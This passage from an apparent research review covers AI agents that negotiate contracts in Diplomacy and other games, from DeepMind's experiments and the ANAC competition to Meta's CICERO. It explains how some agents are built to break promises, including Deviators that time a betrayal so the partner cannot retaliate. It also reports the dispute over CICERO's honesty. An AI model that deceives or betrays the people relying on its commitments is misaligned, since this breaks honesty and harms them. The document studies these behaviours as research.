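The disagreement values so far assume that a player who makes no deal with this partner makes none at all, but usually it could sign with somebody else. If Red could get a winning chance of 0.16 from a deal with Blue, then 0.16 is Red's disagreement value in its talks with Green. The even deal now scores 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, and the deal that favors Red scores 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004. The deal that favors Red becomes the better one once Red's alternative is worth more than 0.155.

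Blue has alternatives too, so the agent has to estimate everyone's prospects together, which it does by repeatedly simulating the whole round of negotiations. In each repetition, it assumes that every pair of players would sign the contract with the highest Nash score, given the current disagreement values. It then moves each player's disagreement value part of the way toward what that player could get from its best deal with anyone else. If it moved the values all the way, the predicted partners could keep switching back and forth. Afterwards, the agent offers each player the contract with the highest score.

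In the second stage, the agent again uses the Nash score to rate the contracts on offer. If several partners have acceptable contracts, it finds the highest-scoring one with each partner, then picks the one that gives itself the best chance of winning.

### The gain in Diplomacy

In the experiments of Kramár and colleagues, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. A negotiator gains more when it has more potential partners, so the advantage is largest with six negotiators and one silent agent. A lone negotiator has nobody to sign with and should play like a silent agent.

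With six negotiators, and assuming that the seven win rates add up to one, the ratios convert to these shares:

| Protocol | Ratio | Share of each negotiator | Share of the silent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose-Choose | 2.49 | 15.6% | 6.3% |
| Mutual Proposal | 1.56 | 15.1% | 9.7% |

The effect is much too large to be luck. Over 10,000 games, chance would typically change the silent agent's 6.3% by at most half a percentage point either way, which puts the ratio between about 2.3 and 2.7.

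As usual with six agents against one, the ratio is high mostly because the lone agent does badly. It falls eight percentage points below average, while each negotiator rises only 1.3 points above. If only three of the seven agents could negotiate, each would get the same 15.6% with a ratio of only 1.18.

Propose-Choose probably works better than Mutual Proposal because its contracts fix every order, which guarantees that a supporting unit's order matches its partner's move. The peace contracts in Mutual Proposal can only stop two players from hurting each other. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of the contract type, and Kramár and colleagues note that a different contract might make Mutual Proposal stronger.

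The comparison has unusually few confounds, since both kinds of agent have the same networks and choose their moves in the same way. This similarity also helps the negotiators. An agent predicts its rivals by sampling from networks very similar to theirs, so it should estimate a deal's value more accurately than it would against unfamiliar opponents. Under Propose-Choose, the negotiators also knew which players were silent and never wasted their one choice on them.

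The experiment may understate what contracts can do, because the networks learned from games without communication. The value network therefore estimates winning chances as if nobody would make another contract. A program trained with contracts from the start might find positions that are strong only because a partner can be bound to help. Kramár and colleagues suggest building stronger agents by having them learn to play and to make contracts at the same time.

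### Can agents learn to use contracts?

The Baseline Negotiators bargained using a formula their designers gave them. Hughes and colleagues studied whether agents can instead learn to use contracts from winning and losing alone. They used Gifting, a game simple enough to analyze by hand.

Three players each start with five chips of their own color. On each turn, a player must give one chip of its own color to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, nobody has any chips of their own color left, and whoever holds the most chips wins a prize of 1. Players who tie for first share the prize.

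If everyone always discards, all three players finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. Nobody can do better by giving a chip away, since that only helps a rival. But if Red and Green exchange chips while Blue discards, they finish ahead of Blue and get 1/2 each. Either of them could cheat, though. If Red gives Green a single chip and everyone discards the rest, Green wins the whole prize. This is an alliance dilemma, with both greed and fear. Greed tempts Green to cheat and get 1 instead of 1/2, while Red fears trusting a cheat and getting 0 instead of 1/3.

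Hughes and colleagues trained three ordinary learners on this game 10 times, each time from a different random starting point. The agents soon stopped giving and settled into the three-way draw. The researchers then replaced one learner with a program that copied the first learner's actions. The first learner began to give chips, got chips back, and reached a two-way draw with the program. Ordinary learners could therefore learn to cooperate with a partner that already returned favors, but they did not learn to return favors when trained only with each other.

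In the next experiment, each player could propose a simple contract every turn, naming a partner, an action for that partner, and an action it would take itself. If two players submitted the same contract, the game removed all their other options. Each agent had one neural network with two outputs, one for moves and one for contracts, and both learned only from the result of the game.

When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the two learned to exchange chips and consistently shared the prize. Each one's share rose from 1/3 to 1/2, and the third agent got nothing. The result resembles the one in Diplomacy, but in this experiment the agents had to learn which contracts to sign.

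When all three agents could sign contracts, each tried to form a pair and leave the third out. During training, their rewards became erratic, and they discarded less and signed more. In 50 games played after training, agents who signed more gifting contracts finished with more chips. This correlation is weak evidence that signing is a good strategy, because a contract to exchange gifts gives each signer a chip by definition.

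### A penalty instead of a guarantee

Removing every forbidden move is drastic, and courts rarely enforce agreements that way. Hughes and colleagues therefore tested contracts that agents could break for a penalty. After signing, an agent had six time steps to take the promised action or lose 1 point. The whole prize was worth 1 point, so an agent couldn't profit from a breach even if it turned a certain loss into an outright win.

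The penalty created a new problem because agents would learn to refuse contracts before they played well enough to keep them. At the start of training, agents move at random and often fail to do what they promised. They can avoid the penalty either by keeping contracts or by never signing any, and refusing is much easier to learn.

The researchers solved this by forcing the agents to practice with contracts. Whenever two agents had no current contract, the system picked a random one for them and made each propose it with a probability of at least 0.5. This sometimes bound agents to contracts they wouldn't have chosen, and they learned that they could fulfill them. The researchers measured the results in separate games without forced signing.

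At first the agents signed contracts in which both promised to discard, which gained them nothing. Later they learned to sign contracts for exchanging gifts, and pairs began to win 1/2 each while the third player got nothing. They gave away fewer chips than agents with fully binding contracts did. Hughes and colleagues think this is because agents still broke some contracts, so relying on a partner was still risky. The penalty made breaking a contract unprofitable, but it couldn't prevent mistakes by agents that were still learning.

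### Binding deals that didn't help

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest for negotiating programs, produced a very different result from these experiments, which suggested that almost any Diplomacy program would benefit from binding agreements. The competition introduced a Diplomacy league in 2017, played on a software platform called BANDANA. Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of their agents. An existing program called D-Brane chose every agent's moves and always obeyed the deals.

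*Agent Madoff*, a paper by one entrant (Tan, 2019), describes the deals available on the platform, which gave the agent no opportunity to cheat. Players could promise a particular order in a particular season, such as French support for a move in the spring of 1903. Several powers could also agree to keep out of a list of provinces, for example by making Belgium a demilitarized zone. Unlike DeepMind's contracts, these deals could cover later turns and include more than two players. The platform also kept commitments consistent, so a player that had promised to move a unit from Belgium to Holland couldn't promise another player to move it to Picardy.

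*Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag et al., 2020) reports that no entrant in 2017 or 2018 outperformed even an agent that didn't negotiate. For 2019, the organizers kept the setup almost the same but made the task slightly easier by giving the negotiating agents countries that work well together.

The 2019 competition had two rounds. In the first, four copies of an entrant played against three silent copies of D-Brane. D-Brane scored 15.15 and the five entrants scored between 14.47 and 14.75, so none passed the round.

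In the second round, the entrants played against each other, with a silent D-Brane and two agents from earlier years filling the other seats. One entrant was too slow to take part. The seven players' scores add up to 34, the number of supply centers on the board, so each score is evidently the average number of centers a player held. An equal share would be 4.86.

| Agent | Average score | Its proposals that others accepted |
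|---|---|---|
| Oslo A | 6.68 | 4,393 |
| D-Brane, silent | 5.56 | none |
| DipBrain | 5.06 | 4,373 |
| Saitama | 4.88 | 9,091 |
| BackstabAgent | 4.20 | 6,585 |

Only Oslo A did better than the silent agent. Saitama got more than twice as many proposals accepted as Oslo A but finished with 1.8 fewer centers. Saitama still won the competition because no agent met the full challenge, and in that case the rules gave first place to the agent with the most accepted proposals.

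Oslo A used D-Brane to choose moves as if there were no agreements, then asked other players to support those moves. Its designers had written code for accepting other players' proposals and making counteroffers, but bugs kept it from working, so Oslo A received support without ever agreeing to anyone else's requests. Since it otherwise played D-Brane's moves, the difference between their scores, 1.12 centers, is a fair estimate of how much this one-sided support added.

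The strategy depends on generous opponents. In the first round, where Oslo A could partner only with copies of itself, no copy ever accepted a proposal. A Baseline Negotiator would also score a one-sided request at zero unless giving the support improved its own position.

Oslo A made no deals in that first round, so it should have played exactly like D-Brane, yet it scored 14.62 to D-Brane's 15.15. The gap presumably came from chance or from the countries assigned to each side. The other entrants scored very close to Oslo A. The first round therefore shows that their deals didn't help, but it is poor evidence that the deals did harm. The second round is better evidence of harm, since three of the four entrants that made deals finished below the silent agent.

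### Why the entrants gained so little

Aydoğan and colleagues point out that most entrants proposed deals only for the current turn. They argue that two players rarely both benefit at once, so a good negotiator has to help now in exchange for a favor later. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's contracts also cover only one turn, and the agents that used them gained a lot. Those agents had a way to tell whether a contract for this turn would improve their chances over the rest of the game.

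The organizers also conclude that entrants often made deals that left them worse off, and this seems closer to the main cause. Agents on BANDANA had no formula for the value of a deal and had to rely on rules of thumb. Tan writes that Agent Madoff starts each province at 10 if it has a supply center and 1 if it doesn't, then adds 0.3 times the sum of the neighboring provinces' starting values. A supply center whose neighbors start at 1, 10 and 1 gets 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 13.6. The agent then divides every value by the largest one on the map. The values stay the same all game, no matter who owns a province or where the armies are.

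When another player asks Agent Madoff to support a move into an empty province, it accepts with probability

0.3 × friendliness + 0.2 × (1 − strength) + 0.5 × (1 − need).

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. Friendliness rises when the other player supports the agent and falls when that player attacks. Strength depends on how many centers the other player has, and need depends on what the agent had planned for the unit. If a neutral player with nine centers asks for help from a unit that would otherwise stand still, all three quantities are 0.5 and the agent accepts half the time.

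Some of the formula is sensible, such as the preference for helping weaker players and those who have helped before. But it leaves out what the agent gets in return and whether the resulting position is better or worse. A Baseline Negotiator would compare its chance of winning with and without the deal before agreeing.

Other differences between the two projects may have affected the results. Many entries in the competition had bugs, and the organizers suspect that entrants had too little time to design a sophisticated agent for such a complex game. The competition also counted supply centers, while Kramár and colleagues counted wins, and DeepMind's agents didn't use D-Brane to choose their moves. The comparison therefore can't show exactly how much the better estimates contributed.

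Because the rules enforced agreements, no entrant ever lost a unit to a broken one. But enforcement also removed a protection that players have in ordinary Diplomacy, where they can still back out of a deal if they notice a mistake before writing orders. On BANDANA, once an agent had accepted a bad deal, D-Brane carried it out.

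## Experiments in which agreements can be broken and punished

Without enforcement, an agent can back out of a bad deal but risks its partner backing out of a good one. Kramár and colleagues studied this by letting their Diplomacy agents sign contracts and then give any legal orders. Players negotiated as before, signing either peace contracts (Mutual Proposal) or contracts that fix every order for the coming turn (Propose-Choose). The Baseline Negotiators still kept every contract. Their new opponents, called Deviators, differed only in how they chose orders after negotiating.

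### Two kinds of contract-breaker

The Simple Deviator behaves as if it had never signed a contract. It considers any plan for its own units and assumes that its partner may do anything. It breaks a contract only when the plan it chooses happens to violate the terms. It can easily keep a peace contract by accident, because many plans satisfy one, but it is less likely to keep a Propose-Choose contract this way, because only one set of orders is permitted.

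The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep their contract, so when it simulates the next turn, it considers only the partner orders that the contract permits. It then compares the best plan it can find without any restriction on its own orders with the best plan that respects all its contracts. If the unrestricted plan gives it a higher estimated chance of winning, however small the difference, it breaks the contract.

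Suppose France has signed a peace contract with Germany. It can keep its units at home or send them against Munich, which would leave Paris exposed. Its estimated chances of winning depend on what it assumes about Germany:

| France's plan | Germany may do anything | Germany keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Attack Munich | 0.14 | 0.18 |

A Simple Deviator playing France would assume that Germany may do anything, so it would stay at home. A Conditional Deviator would attack, which is worthwhile only because Germany has promised not to enter Paris.

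### How much the promise-keepers lost

The researchers again varied the mixture of agents, using one to six Deviators and filling the remaining seats with Baseline Negotiators. Even the Simple Deviators won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators, and the Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. Kramár and colleagues plot the ratio for each mixture, and the largest is almost three.

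The effect of a given ratio on a promise-keeper's share of wins depends on how many Deviators it faces. By the earlier conversion, if the ratio were between two and three, six promise-keepers facing a single Deviator would each win 11% to 12.5% of games, not far below the average of 14.3%. A lone promise-keeper facing six Deviators would win only 5% to 8%.

A broken contract hurts a Baseline Negotiator because the agent has given up some of its own best moves and planned its turn around orders that its partner never gives.

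The Baseline Negotiator also does not learn from broken contracts. Even if a Deviator has broken fifty in a row, the Baseline Negotiator will still consider a fifty-first and assume that the Deviator will keep it. The measured loss therefore comes both from keeping promises and from trusting known promise-breakers, and it is probably much larger than the loss of an honest player who kept track of who broke contracts.

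### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues tested two agents that negotiate and play like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them, and then treat that partner differently for the rest of the game. They respond only to breaches of their own contracts, so if France breaks a contract with Germany, Italy does not treat France any differently.

The Binary Negotiator makes no more proposals to a player that has broken an agreement with it, and accepts none from that player. A Deviator that has betrayed every Binary Negotiator in the game must play on without partners, much like a silent agent among negotiators. When contracts were binding, a silent agent facing six negotiators won roughly 6.3% of games under Propose-Choose and 9.7% under Mutual Proposal. The Deviator should do better than that because it has already profited from its breaches.

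The Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the breaker lose. Instead of choosing the move with the highest chance of winning for itself, it chooses the one with the highest value of

*V*ᵢ − *α* · *V*ⱼ,

where *V*ᵢ is its own chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the breaker's, and *α* sets how much weight the punishment gets. With *α* = 0 the agent doesn't punish at all, and with a very large *α* it disregards its own chances. The researchers used *α* = 1.

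Suppose a Sanctioning Agent can choose between two moves. The first gives it a 0.15 chance of winning and the breaker 0.20, for a score of −0.05. The second gives it 0.13 and the breaker 0.10, for a score of 0.03. It chooses the second move, lowering its own chance of winning by 0.02 to lower the breaker's by 0.10. Any *α* above 0.2 would lead to the same choice.

The agent never breaks a contract itself. If several players have broken contracts with it, it subtracts all their chances of winning from its score. It also uses this altered score to decide whether to offer peace and which Propose-Choose contract to pick, so it may sign a deal with a third player because the deal hurts a player who broke a contract.

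The breaker's loss has to benefit somebody, because the chances of all seven players add up to one. Let *O* be the combined chance of the players who have not broken a contract with the agent. Then *V*ⱼ = 1 − *V*ᵢ − *O*, and with *α* = 1 the agent's score becomes

*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ = 2*V*ᵢ + *O* − 1.

A Sanctioning Agent therefore plays as if it valued each innocent player's chance of winning half as much as its own. In the example, its choice raises the other five players' combined chance of winning from 0.65 to 0.77.

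### Why a majority matters

Kramár and colleagues tested both defenses against Conditional Deviators, again with one to six Deviators per game. Binary Negotiators either won more often than the Deviators or greatly reduced the Deviators' advantage, though the Deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents did better. Whenever they outnumbered the Deviators, with at least four of the seven players, a Deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent.

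When the other six players are all Sanctioning Agents, a Deviator can make up to six enemies, and each new breach may add one. The number of Sanctioning Agents also determines who benefits from a punishment. In the move where the punisher loses 0.02 and the breaker loses 0.10, the other five players would gain 0.024 each if they shared the 0.12 equally. If all five are Sanctioning Agents, they and the punisher gain 0.10 in total, even though the punisher loses.

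With two Sanctioning Agents and five Deviators, the same punishment barely benefits the Sanctioning Agents. The one that isn't punishing gains 0.024, so the pair gains 0.004 in total. The other four Deviators gain 0.096 between them, nearly as much as the breaker loses. A lone Sanctioning Agent whose six opponents have all betrayed it can't usefully punish anyone. Its score is then 2*V*ᵢ − 1, so it chooses the same orders as an agent that only tries to win.

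These games show that sanctioning can defeat agents that break contracts at every opportunity, but not that it deters them, because a Conditional Deviator can't predict the punishment. It simulates only one turn, and its value network was trained on games without contracts.

### A deviator that waits

To test deterrence, the researchers built a Learned Deviator, an agent that keeps its contracts until conditions favor a breach. After the Deviator betrays a defensive agent, that agent will not sign with it again in the same game, so the Deviator has to decide when to use its one chance to betray each partner.

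The Learned Deviator bases this decision on two numbers. The first is the immediate gain, which is its estimated chance of winning under its best plan minus its chance under the best plan that keeps its contracts. The second measures the threat of retaliation. To compute it, the agent finds the contract partner with the best chance of winning after the breach, then takes the smaller of that partner's chance and the combined chance of all players other than the two of them.

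Three positions for a French Learned Deviator show how the retaliation measure works:

| Situation after the breach | France's chance | Strongest partner's chance | Everyone else's chance | Retaliation measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A partner of middling strength | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Only weak partners | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| One dominant partner | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

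France has the most to lose by provoking a partner that is strong enough to hurt it and would otherwise have fought somebody else. A weak partner can't do much damage, and a dominant one already has a strong reason to attack because it and France are the only serious contenders left.

The Learned Deviator plays like a Baseline Negotiator until the first turn on which the gain is above one threshold and the retaliation measure is below another. From then on, it plays like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers set the thresholds by trying a grid of values and looking for the pair with which the agent won most often. For each pair, they played over 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents.

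| Result with the best thresholds | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Win rate in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Win-rate ratio to Sanctioning Agents | 1.017 | 1.010 |

A ratio of 1.017 means the Learned Deviator won about 14.5% of the games and each Sanctioning Agent about 14.25%. Under Propose-Choose, the shares were 14.4% and 14.3%. Against agents that never punished, Conditional Deviators had won two to three times as often as those agents.

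Even this small advantage is uncertain. The Learned Deviator finished only 0.2 percentage points above an equal share, and over 40,000 games, chance alone would typically move a share of 14.5% by nearly that much in either direction. Choosing the best result from a grid of settings also favors lucky ones. The best possible thresholds can't do worse than tie, since an agent with impossibly strict thresholds would never break a contract, but the experiment doesn't show whether careful betrayal does any better than that against six Sanctioning Agents.

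The win rate of about 53% in games with a breach doesn't show how much breaking contracts helped. The Learned Deviator waited until it had a lot to gain and little to lose, so it would probably have won many of those games anyway. Breaches were also rare. If the agent won 53.1% of the games in which it broke a contract but only 14.5% of all games, at most about 27% of its games included a breach.

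The 99.8% rate of kept contracts, or one broken in 500, also needs careful interpretation because it counts all contracts equally, although most of them matter little to the result. A partner that trusted the Learned Deviator would almost always be right, but would be wrong when the Deviator had the most to gain and the partner was least able to respond.

*Vote-Left* (2026) proves a version of this last-turn problem for The Traitors, a game in which players vote to banish suspected traitors. Under the voting strategy it analyzes, a large enough loyal majority is sure to vote out anyone who departs from the strategy, but only if the game lasts until the next day.

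Human Diplomacy players sometimes follow the same pattern, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the resemblance may come from the game itself, because betrayal is advantageous when the victim would find it hard to respond. The tuning could instead have produced an agent that betrays early, since a Learned Deviator with loose enough thresholds is the same as a Conditional Deviator, which does badly against six Sanctioning Agents.

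### Why punishers might stop punishing

Sanctioning Agents punish because their designers built them to. An agent that could change its own behavior might stop punishing or start breaking contracts. Kramár and colleagues examined both possibilities in a supplementary analysis and concluded that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only at a near-equilibrium, in which one agent can gain a little by changing its behavior while the others keep theirs.

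As long as nobody breaks a contract, Sanctioning Agents and Baseline Negotiators play identically and win equally often. Since the willingness to punish then has no effect on results, learning does not reinforce it, and it could fade unnoticed. Once enough agents had lost it, breaking contracts would be advantageous again.

An agent that punishes a breach lowers its own chance of winning. In the example above, the punisher's chance falls by 0.02, while that of each of the five bystanders rises by 0.024, so every agent would prefer somebody else to do the punishing. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) calls this the second-order free-rider problem, in which agents benefit from a cooperative society that punishers maintain but leave the punishing to others. Cooperation can break down if everyone does this.

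*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) builds the same conflict into a game for language models, in which players in groups contribute to a common pool and can spend one token to destroy three of another player's. Bystanders benefit only if the punished player behaves better afterwards. In Diplomacy, they also benefit immediately, because their chances of winning rise as those of the player who broke the agreement fall. This makes it even more tempting to leave the punishing to others.

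*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) simulated simple learning agents and found that they cooperated less as punishers had to give up more of their own payoff to punish. The decline was sudden when punishments were severe. Over a range of these payoff losses, the population could settle into either widespread cooperation or almost complete defection, depending on its history. Nobody has tested whether Diplomacy agents behave similarly, but if they do, a near-equilibrium might look stable for a long time and then collapse, and reducing the punishers' losses again might not restore it.

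Proofs that punishment can sustain cooperation often avoid this problem. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to get language models to cooperate, uses a strategy that cooperates until somebody defects and then punishes. In the paper's proof, the threat doesn't have to be credible for this to be an ordinary (Nash) equilibrium, because nobody ever has to punish if everyone follows the plan. But in a population of learning agents, some will break agreements while experimenting or by mistake, and the others must then take a loss to punish them or let the breach pass.

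In Hughes and colleagues' penalty experiment, the game fined agents for breaking contracts, so no player had to give up anything to punish a breach. This avoids second-order free-riding, but it requires an outside authority that can see every breach and collect the fine.

### What the experiments leave out

The Learned Deviator is a fairly weak test of the defense. It has only two adjustable thresholds, and it negotiates exactly like an honest agent, so it never seeks a contract in order to profit from breaking it. A more capable traitor might offer peace to the one neighbor it planned to attack, or work out which partner it could betray with the weakest response from the others. A small advantage for this agent therefore doesn't show that a better one would also gain little.

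The policy and value networks also stayed fixed throughout. An agent trained on games with breakable contracts might learn to spot, several turns ahead, a chance to gain by breaking one and prepare for it. It might equally learn to avoid leaving itself exposed to an ally. Such training could help either side, so it is hard to say which way the fixed networks bias the results.

The agents could detect every breach, because each contract listed exactly which orders it allowed. In ordinary conversation, players may disagree about what somebody promised, and Wongkamjan and colleagues note that a broken commitment may be an honest mistake. The defensive agents respond to a single breach for the rest of the game, however small or accidental it was.

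A rule this strict could cause a lot of harm among agents that make mistakes. Suppose an honest agent signs 100 contracts in a game and has a 1% chance of accidentally breaking each one. The chance that it breaks at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so most games would include a permanent feud between players who both meant to cooperate. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance would still be almost 10%. Forgiving a first breach would reduce the problem, but it would also let a deliberate traitor betray once without punishment. The main experiments included no agent that forgives.

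Contracts also covered only one turn, so the agents never traded help now for help later. In such a trade, the player who receives help first can give nothing back. Longer contracts would offer more chances for profitable betrayal, but a player who broke one would also lose a more valuable relationship, so the effect on the results is hard to guess.

The agents could exchange only formal proposals. They couldn't spread rumors, warn a partner that their plans had changed, apologize for a mistake, or tell the other players who had betrayed them. Reporting betrayals could strengthen the defense considerably. Only victims retaliated in these experiments, so a Deviator that betrayed one partner could keep signing contracts with the other five. If bystanders also refused to deal with it, a single breach would hurt the Deviator much more. But bystanders would then have to decide whether to believe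 the accusation, and a player could ruin an honest rival by inventing one.

Each game also had only two types of agent, all using the same networks, and no human players. People may anticipate a late betrayal sooner than these agents did, or punish betrayals less consistently.

### Repeated games, reputations and courts

Kramár and colleagues suggest several additions that might keep cooperation from eroding. Agents could play many games against the same opponents, carry reputations from one interaction to the next, or rely on something like a court that provides remedies for broken contracts. Later researchers have tried versions of these ideas with language models, though in other games, most of which don't have a fixed total to divide among the players as Diplomacy does.

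If agents played repeatedly with the same opponents, a late betrayal would hurt the traitor in later games, a consequence it now lacks. The earlier results for silent agents allow a rough estimate of the harm. Under Propose-Choose, a player with whom nobody would sign contracts might have about a 6.3% chance of winning the next game instead of 14.3%, a loss of eight percentage points. A breach that raised the traitor's chance of winning the current game by five percentage points would then not be worthwhile. A breach that raised it by 30 points would still be worthwhile unless the others refused to deal with the traitor for at least four games. Repeated play should therefore deter small betrayals easily, but decisive ones would be much harder to deter.

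Agents also need to remember information that helps them predict how other players will behave. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) has language models play repeated games of Avalon, in which players have secret loyalties. After each game, the agents learn everyone's role and write notes about one another for later games. These notes may record that a player was on the evil side, but that was the player's role in that game and may be a poor guide to how they will behave in the next. A Diplomacy agent could make a similar error by remembering that a player attacked it but not whether that player had promised peace.

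An accurate reputation is useful only if agents act on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. A proposal needed four of the five votes, and one agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each project, each agent updated its trust scores for the others. By the fifth project in the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of their assessments.

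Giving agents these trust scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of agreements. The researchers then also told the agents how to use the scores when proposing and voting. In the most successful case, with the model Grok 4.1 Fast and a different mix of negotiators, the agreement rate rose from 45.5% without trust scores to 68.5%. The same instructions with a meaningless score of 0.5 for everyone produced only 49%, so the agents needed both the information and a rule for using it. The saboteur in this experiment voted against deals rather than breaking promises. The result is still relevant to the design of Sanctioning Agents, which have such a rule built in, because an agent that only remembered who had betrayed it might not change its play enough to deter anyone.

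Reputation may also help a group without making it more peaceful. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language-model agents announced whether they would attack and could then do something else. Giving them a memory of one another's reputations raised the survival rate from 26% to 32% when the instructions didn't explicitly permit lying, and from 40% to 47% when they did. The number of attacks barely changed. Explicit permission to lie also raised survival, so survival in this simulation doesn't reliably show whether agents kept their word.

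*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several of the proposed remedies in one simulated marketplace. Eighteen language-model agents each produced one good, needed two others, and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. The simulation ran for 200 rounds, and from round 51 the researchers added growing numbers of programs that always cheated. The scores below are the average gain of an honest agent, summed over the rounds.

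| Remedy | Rounds 1–50, no cheating programs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None, conversation only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 685 |

All three remedies did worse than conversation alone. Under costly sanctions, an agent could give up one unit of its own gains to take three from another agent. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to free-riding, with each agent leaving the punishment to others. Free-riding alone can't explain it, because a market where nobody punished anyone should have performed about as well as the one without sanctions, and this market was already 41% behind before the first cheating program arrived. The agents may have damaged one another with needless sanctions, or the extra option may have distracted them from trading.

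The complaints system is puzzling for a similar reason. Ng and Shen think the filing fee and the fines for false complaints discouraged victims from using it. But the fee was one unit and a successful complaint paid the victim three, so a justified complaint gained the victim two units. The researchers ran each condition only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

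## Games against people

In DeepMind's contract games, programs exchanged formal offers with other programs. People negotiate in their own words and lie when it suits them, and an honest agent can't tell in advance who will. The main test of such an agent came in 2022, when Meta entered CICERO in an online Diplomacy league. The league did not enforce agreements, and CICERO's human opponents could say whatever they liked. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe CICERO's conversation as "largely honest and helpful" in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

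### How CICERO's messages follow its moves

CICERO's two main parts are a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. Before each message, the planner gives the language model an "intent", which contains the orders CICERO plans to give this turn and a set of orders for the player it is talking to. If CICERO is playing Italy and the intent is to enter Bulgaria with Austrian support, the language model may write a message requesting that support from Austria.

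CICERO always uses the orders it currently plans to give as its own side of the intent. It fills in the other player's side with the orders that would help CICERO most, chosen from those the player might plausibly give. Its suggestions are therefore self-interested even when it describes its own plans truthfully.

The language model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games, but nobody had recorded what the senders were planning. Their final orders are a poor guide, because some senders lied and others changed their plans after later messages. The researchers therefore trained another model to infer which orders a message implied. To give it mostly sincere examples, they removed the 5% of turns they estimated were most likely to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

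To label a message, this model used the conversation only up to that point, followed by invented messages in which both players confirmed their orders. If a person playing England promised to support France and then attacked it, the model would label the promise with the order to support, because the words implied that order. The language model could then learn to write such a promise when the planned order was to give support, even though the original sender was lying. On a small test set, the labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

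Diplomacy experts judged that 93% of CICERO's messages fit its planned orders, before any filtering. One filter then removed messages that seemed to contradict the plan. In a separate test, it caught 65% of contradictions. Another filter estimated how each message would affect the other players' moves and removed those that would make CICERO's plan less valuable, which kept CICERO from warning a player it was about to attack.

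### Why it could still break a promise

CICERO makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. A conversation with Germany can therefore change a plan that CICERO has already described to England, and the design doesn't require CICERO to tell England about the change.

To choose its final orders, CICERO looks for the set of orders *a* with the highest value of

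*u*(*a*) + 0.003 · ln *τ*(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is its expected score and *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a human would give those orders after the same conversations. People usually do what they have just said they will do, so the second term tends to favor keeping a promise, but its effect is small. Suppose the promised orders have a probability of 0.5 and a betrayal has a probability of 0.01. The promised orders then get a bonus of 0.003 × ln 50, or about 0.012. If scores run from 0 to 1, CICERO will betray its partner whenever that raises its expected score by more than 1.2 percentage points. This makes it only a little more reluctant than DeepMind's Conditional Deviator, which breaks a contract for any expected gain.

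CICERO is even less bound by its promises about later turns. The intent includes some future orders, but these come from a model that imitates human players, and the planner doesn't have to follow them. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that CICERO doesn't consider how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. An agreement to keep a border empty for several years lasts only as long as the planner keeps choosing moves that respect it.

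CICERO predicts other players' orders from what people tend to do after similar conversations and from what would benefit each player. It has no separate lie detector. In one example, CICERO, playing France, proposes ending a fight with England. England agrees on condition that the French armies leave Kiel and Holland. CICERO withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

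CICERO doesn't seek revenge if someone betrays it. Its research team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, explained that people often hurt their own position to get even, while CICERO tries to maximize its own score. The agent has neither the binding contracts nor the deliberate sanctioning that protected honest agents in DeepMind's experiments.

### The league result

CICERO played 40 games against 82 people between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

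An equal share would be 14.3%, so CICERO did about as well as a lone agent with a win-rate ratio of 2.1. Most of these scores don't come from outright wins, though. If nobody had 18 centers by the end of 1908, each player's score was proportional to the square of their number of centers. For example, if five players finished with 12, 8, 6, 5 and 3 centers, the leader would score 144 / 278, or 52%, and the second player 23%. Players could therefore gain from an alliance even if only one ally could finish first.

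The rules also gave every game a known last turn, and players couldn't see one another's usernames. Any trust CICERO earned in a game could therefore help it only within that game.

The opponents in those games didn't know they were playing a program, and none of their messages during play suggested that they had noticed. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which Bakhtin and colleagues suspect helped hide CICERO's mistakes. They expect longer negotiations to be harder for it. The league included both new and experienced players, so the result doesn't show how CICERO would do against only experts.

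### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, told Courthouse News that he found Meta's description of CICERO suspicious because a player gains an advantage by betraying allies at pivotal moments. He and his colleagues examined the game records that Meta had released. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) write that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it when making it and then to keep it. They found cases in which CICERO failed each requirement.

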